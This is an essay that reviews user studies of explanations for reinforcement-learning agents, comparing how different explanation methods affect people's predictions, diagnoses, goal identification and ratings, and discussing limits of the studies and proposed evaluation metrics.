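Boggess and colleagues ran two smaller studies of their 2026 method, which deals with robots that have no shared clock. Twenty people answered questions about which robots do each job and in what order. They saw a table of jobs and a written list of rules about the order of the jobs, instead of the Hasse diagrams. They got 4.25 out of 6 questions right, compared with 3.1 when they had a separate graph for each robot. The researchers told them their scores before asking for ratings, and completeness was again the only scale with a significant difference.

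Another 21 people read answers that separated what "must" happen from what "may" happen. On "when", "why not" and "what" questions alike, they scored more than two standard deviations higher than with answers that listed only definite conditions. The uncertain conditions did not slow them down, and this time the ratings rose on all seven scales.

### Predicting the next action

Madumal and colleagues compared four groups of people who watched an agent play StarCraft II. One group received brief causal explanations, another received detailed causal explanations, a third received a list of relevant variables, and a fourth received no explanation. Participants then predicted the agent's actions, and brief causal explanations led to better predictions. If the explanations made no difference, gaps as large as those between the groups would appear less than 1% of the time.

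Trust was harder to produce. Madumal and colleagues suggest that it requires more interaction, or that their agent is "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent is a poor player, a good explanation should lower people's trust in it, so it is a mistake to count every rise in trust as a success.

Zhang and colleagues asked 29 university students to predict the next move of a search-and-rescue agent, first without an explanation and then with one. The explanations came from four sources: a language model given the path through a decision tree, a language model given samples of the agent's states and actions, a template that turned the tree path directly into text, and a human expert.

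The researchers report the results as odds ratios. Odds are the number of right predictions for each wrong one, and an odds ratio of 4 means the odds are four times as high.

| Path-based explanations compared with | Odds ratio for a correct prediction |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 4.01 |
| State-based explanations | 14.15 |
| Template text | 18.14 |
| Human expert's explanations | No significant difference |

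If the ratios are comparable with each other, they imply that students predicted less accurately with a bad explanation than with none. If students got half their predictions right without an explanation, they would get 80% right with a path-based explanation, 22% with a state-based one and 18% with the template. The state-based explanations often said the agent was rescuing when it was searching, and a student who believed this would predict the wrong move.

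The template and path-based explanations contain the same rules but had surprisingly different effects. The template's list of tests on rooms and rubble evidently confused people, while a language model's explanation of what those tests mean overall helped them. The language model also inferred a strategy from the rules, so the explanations differ in more than style.

The students' preferences did not match how much the explanations helped their predictions. They showed no significant preference for path-based explanations over state-based ones, although the path-based ones had helped far more. They preferred the human expert's explanations to the path-based ones, although both led to similar predictions. In interviews, some students said they had noticed that a state-based explanation didn't fit the agent's strategy but still liked it as much or more, because it could have been true of a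 different agent.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the students to mark false statements. The students' marks were not significantly related to the actual hallucinations (odds ratio 1.62), and the researchers conclude that people cannot reliably detect hallucinations. But the reported standard error is consistent with a true ratio between about 0.3 and 10, so the study was too small to rule out that people can spot a good share of them. A designer would still be unwise to rely on people to do so.

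### Finding out why an agent failed

Singh and colleagues built a reverse world model, which generates images of the scene the agent expected. They tested it on 70 people from an online platform, who watched an agent fail to make coffee properly in four altered kitchens. After each video, participants chose one of four objects and one of four phrases to name the cause, so a guess had a 1 in 16 chance (about 6%) of being right. Everyone saw four snapshots of each attempt. The 37 people in the treatment group also saw a generated image next to each snapshot, while the 33 in the control group had no explanation.

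| What the researchers did to the kitchen | Correct with images | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| All four kitchens | 65% | 27% |

The treatment group also reported more satisfaction, more trust and a lower mental workload, and the two groups took about the same time.

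In the most interesting case, the agent went wrong because its policy depended on the non-essential object. The recipe didn't need that object, so nobody could work out the cause from the recipe. The images helped, but nearly three quarters of the people who saw them still missed the cause.

The images may have helped mainly by letting people spot differences. Each agent had trained in only one kitchen, so a picture of that kitchen might have been just as useful, but no group in the study saw one. It is also unclear whether the rise in trust was a good thing, since everyone had just watched the agent go wrong four times. However, part of the trust survey referred to "the tool", so participants may have been rating the error reports rather than the agent.

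### Working out what an agent wants

Amitai and colleagues asked people to judge which of two rewards each of three simulated driving agents prioritized. The agents had received different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. Some participants used COViz, which uses video to show the consequences of an alternative action. Others used bar charts of the agent's expected reward from each component, or both methods together. In one study, 115 people each used a single method, and in another, 49 people tried all three.

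| Explanation | Correct (115 people) | Correct (49 people) | Satisfaction out of 7 in each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| COViz and bar charts | 64% | 63% | 5.29 and 5.04 |
| Bar charts | 45% | 48% | 5.06 and 5.06 |
| COViz | 42% | 40% | 4.90 and 5.16 |
| Ordinary videos only | 31% | Not tested | 5.40 |

Satisfaction did not differ significantly, so the people who understood least were about as satisfied as everyone else. Of the 49 participants who tried all three methods, 57% ranked COViz first, although it had the lowest score. In the same group, 53% ranked the combination last, and one participant found it "too confusing for me".

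Amitai and colleagues describe each method on its own as better than guessing. This can only be right if participants had a third answer, such as no preference, because guessing between two answers would score 50%. The advantage of combining the methods appeared in both studies and doesn't depend on whether that claim is right.

The broadest comparison of methods is also about goals. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman with different rewards. One ate dots, one ate energy pills and ghosts, one tried to survive, and one tried to lose a life as quickly as possible. The researchers showed 100 people a game state with an explanation and asked which goal the agent had.

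| What the explanation showed | Form | Goals identified |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent did in a similar situation during training | Video | 53.0% |
| The rewards it expected over the next 40 steps | Text and chart | 34.9% |
| Its next action | Text | 28.7% |
| The parts of the screen that influenced its action most | Marked image | 22.5% |

Guessing would score 25%. The agent that tried to lose a life raised the average for expected rewards to 34.9%. Participants identified it half the time because it was the only one that expected negative rewards. The average for the other three goals was about 30%. This poor result is more believable because the researchers were testing their own method, which retrains an agent to predict its reward at each step.

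The result doesn't mean that words are worse than video. "The agent will move left" fits almost any goal, and a forecast of points doesn't show what earns them. A fairer test of text would have used sentences about outcomes, such as "I will eat the energy pill and then chase the nearest ghost", but nobody in this study read one.

Participants were generally overconfident. For the text about the next action, the more confident they were, the less often they were right. For all four methods, accuracy did not correlate with how easy people found the task or how well they thought they understood the explanation.

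### Learning to play better

Das and colleagues tested whether explanations could teach people to play. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert agent with or without explanations, and then played three more. Connect 4 had 75 participants and Lunar Lander had 105, an average of 15 per group.

In Connect 4, explanations that named a concept, such as blocking a win, improved people's scores more than no explanation did. They also helped more than text that gave only the agent's move, or the move and its value compared with the alternatives. Explanations chosen by the neural network helped about as much as correctly labeled ones, despite the network's errors.

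In Lunar Lander, the same kind of explanation didn't help until the researchers shortened it in two ways. They removed non-urgent concepts and grouped repeated steps into sentences such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt". Only explanations with both changes led to significantly more improvement than no explanation. It is unsurprising that the full explanations didn't help, since nearly all of them listed the same three reasons.

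Participants were scored on their average reward per move, and in Connect 4 the rewards were for the same concepts that the explanations named. A participant who learned to make rows of three would therefore score higher even without winning more games. The study also shows what people learned about the game. They may have learned nothing about the agent, because someone can get better at a game without being able to predict how a particular opponent will play.

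### Contrast or a full description

Contrastive explanations are supposed to save effort by leaving out what the user already knows. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested this in a 20 × 20 maze. Participants memorised the policy of a player called Alice, who goes up if her vertical position is below 10 and down otherwise, but stays put if something is in the way. They then used a decision tree to predict the moves of another player, Bob. The full tree gave Bob's action in every case, while the contrastive tree gave it only where it differed from Alice's and otherwise referred to her policy.

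Small trees had four or five endpoints, and large ones had nine or ten. The researchers told participants to put accuracy before speed and used response time as the main measure.

| Full tree | Contrastive tree | Correct with full tree | Correct with contrastive tree | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | 86% | 80% | Full tree felt easier |
| Small | Large | 83% | 72% | Full tree was faster and felt easier |
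| Large | Large | 90% | 80% | Full tree was faster |
| Large | Small | 84% | 92% | None |

So contrast never had a significant advantage, even when it made the tree much smaller. Accuracy was higher with contrast in that case, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Narayanan and colleagues think contrast might work better than full descriptions that are too large to follow, but they did not test descriptions that large. They also suggest that having to keep Alice's policy in mind may have cancelled out the benefit of a shorter text.

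This is evidence against the assumption that people always find contrast easier. But participants had learned Alice's policy only minutes before, whereas the foil in an ordinary why-question is something the person already expects. The trees also described only what Bob does, so the study leaves open whether people benefit from an answer such as "On your route, the monster would catch me." COViz is closer to that kind of answer, and people who used it alone got 42% of comparisons right, compared with 31% for those who saw ordinary videos.

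### Why ratings can rise without understanding

Ratings and performance rose together in some studies. Participants preferred Singh and colleagues' images to no explanation, and gave higher ratings to the more useful answers in both the 2022 and 2026 studies by Boggess and colleagues. The alternative in these studies was either no explanation or one that seems to have lacked information needed for the questions, so participants could notice that something was missing. Ratings were much less informative when both explanations looked complete, as in the studies by Zhang and colleagues and Amitai and colleagues.

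Readers usually have nothing to check an explanation against, so a false one can look just like a true one. *XRL-Bench* (2024), a set of tests for explanation methods, warns that relying too heavily on human judgments may favour persuasive explanations, because people tend to like simple explanations.

Effort also affects ratings. A video with a bar chart gives people more evidence but also more work, and Amitai and colleagues think mental overload explains its low ranking. In Towers and colleagues' study, people who read only the agent's next action spent longer on correct answers than on wrong ones, probably because they had to imagine how the action would serve each goal. An explanation that prompts this kind of thinking may be useful even if people rate it poorly.

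The findings seem to conflict on how much an explanation should include. Van der Waa and colleagues' participants wanted ample information, Lunar Lander players needed less, and people judging the simulated drivers did better with more. These results are compatible if an explanation mainly needs to contain the facts required for the task. Another reason for firing an engine adds nothing when it is the same every time, but a chart of expected rewards can supply a needed fact that a video doesn't show.

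### Small worlds, short sessions and missing comparisons

The maps in Boggess and colleagues' 2022 study were at most six tiles by six, and even the largest maze in these studies fits on a screen, so participants could often see everything relevant. Explanations might be more valuable to an operator who is watching one robot in a large warehouse and can't see everything relevant, but they would also have to leave out much more.

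Many participants were students or young adults. In the 2022 robot study, 76 of the 116 were aged 18 to 24, and the average ages of participants in the two 2026 studies were 23 and 24. The online samples were more varied, but Narayanan and colleagues excluded 36 of their 87 recruits for failing the practice questions. Their results therefore apply to people who are reasonably comfortable with decision trees, which many users may not be.

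The sessions were also short, with median times of about 14 minutes for Towers and colleagues' survey and 21 minutes for Singh and colleagues' study. After a month with the same robot, a worker might need fewer explanations or might have stopped reading them.

The methods are hard to compare, mainly because nearly every team chose its own baseline. Singh and colleagues compared their images with no explanation, while Boggess and colleagues compared their answers with adaptations of older methods. An improvement from 2.3 to 5.2 in one study and from 27% to 65% in another therefore doesn't show which method is better.

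Groups in an experiment can differ in more than the explanations they receive. In a prediction experiment for *CausalXRL* (2026), one group could inspect a causal model of the agent's decision, while the control group saw how much each feature had contributed to it. Only the control group could look back at earlier states, so a difference in predictions could come from the explanation or from the chance to look back.

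### Proposals for common measures

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, want researchers to test whether explanations are actionable, which they define as able to affect or change what people do. For debugging, they suggest asking people to predict one of four things:

- The agent's next action, or several actions. This is easy to check but sometimes easy to guess, and it means little for an agent that takes thousands of steps. It also rules out explanations that mention the next action.
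- The agent's overall goal. This requires several agents trained with different rewards, as in the Ms. Pacman study.
- The agent's next sub-goal. This suits long tasks, but researchers have no agreed way to establish what the true sub-goal is.
- A change to the situation that would make the agent act differently. Researchers can check this by running the policy, but a counterfactual explanation would give away the answer.

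For people who work with agents, they suggest measuring how well the team does its job and how often its members get in each other's way.

An explanation can change what people do without helping them. The state-based explanations in Zhang and colleagues' study apparently made people's predictions worse. Counting correct answers would reveal this, but someone can predict an action correctly while being wrong about the reason for it. Asking people what would change the agent's action is therefore probably the best test of a "why" explanation.

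*XRL-Bench* instead measures how faithful and stable explanations are, without involving people. These tests are cheaper than user studies, and an explanation can't score well just by being persuasive. But they would not have revealed that students struggle with a list of decision-tree rules, or that a video and a chart work better together.

Winikoff and colleagues propose a scoresheet that records how reliable a system's explanations are, what the developers have done to ensure this, which concepts the explanations use, which types of question they answer, and whether a program generates them. A system can do well on this scoresheet without helping anyone. TalkToAgent, for example, would get credit for answering contrastive and "what if" questions, although its developers ran no user study.

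The item on reliability is still worth having, because participants in a study can't tell whether an explanation is true of the agent.
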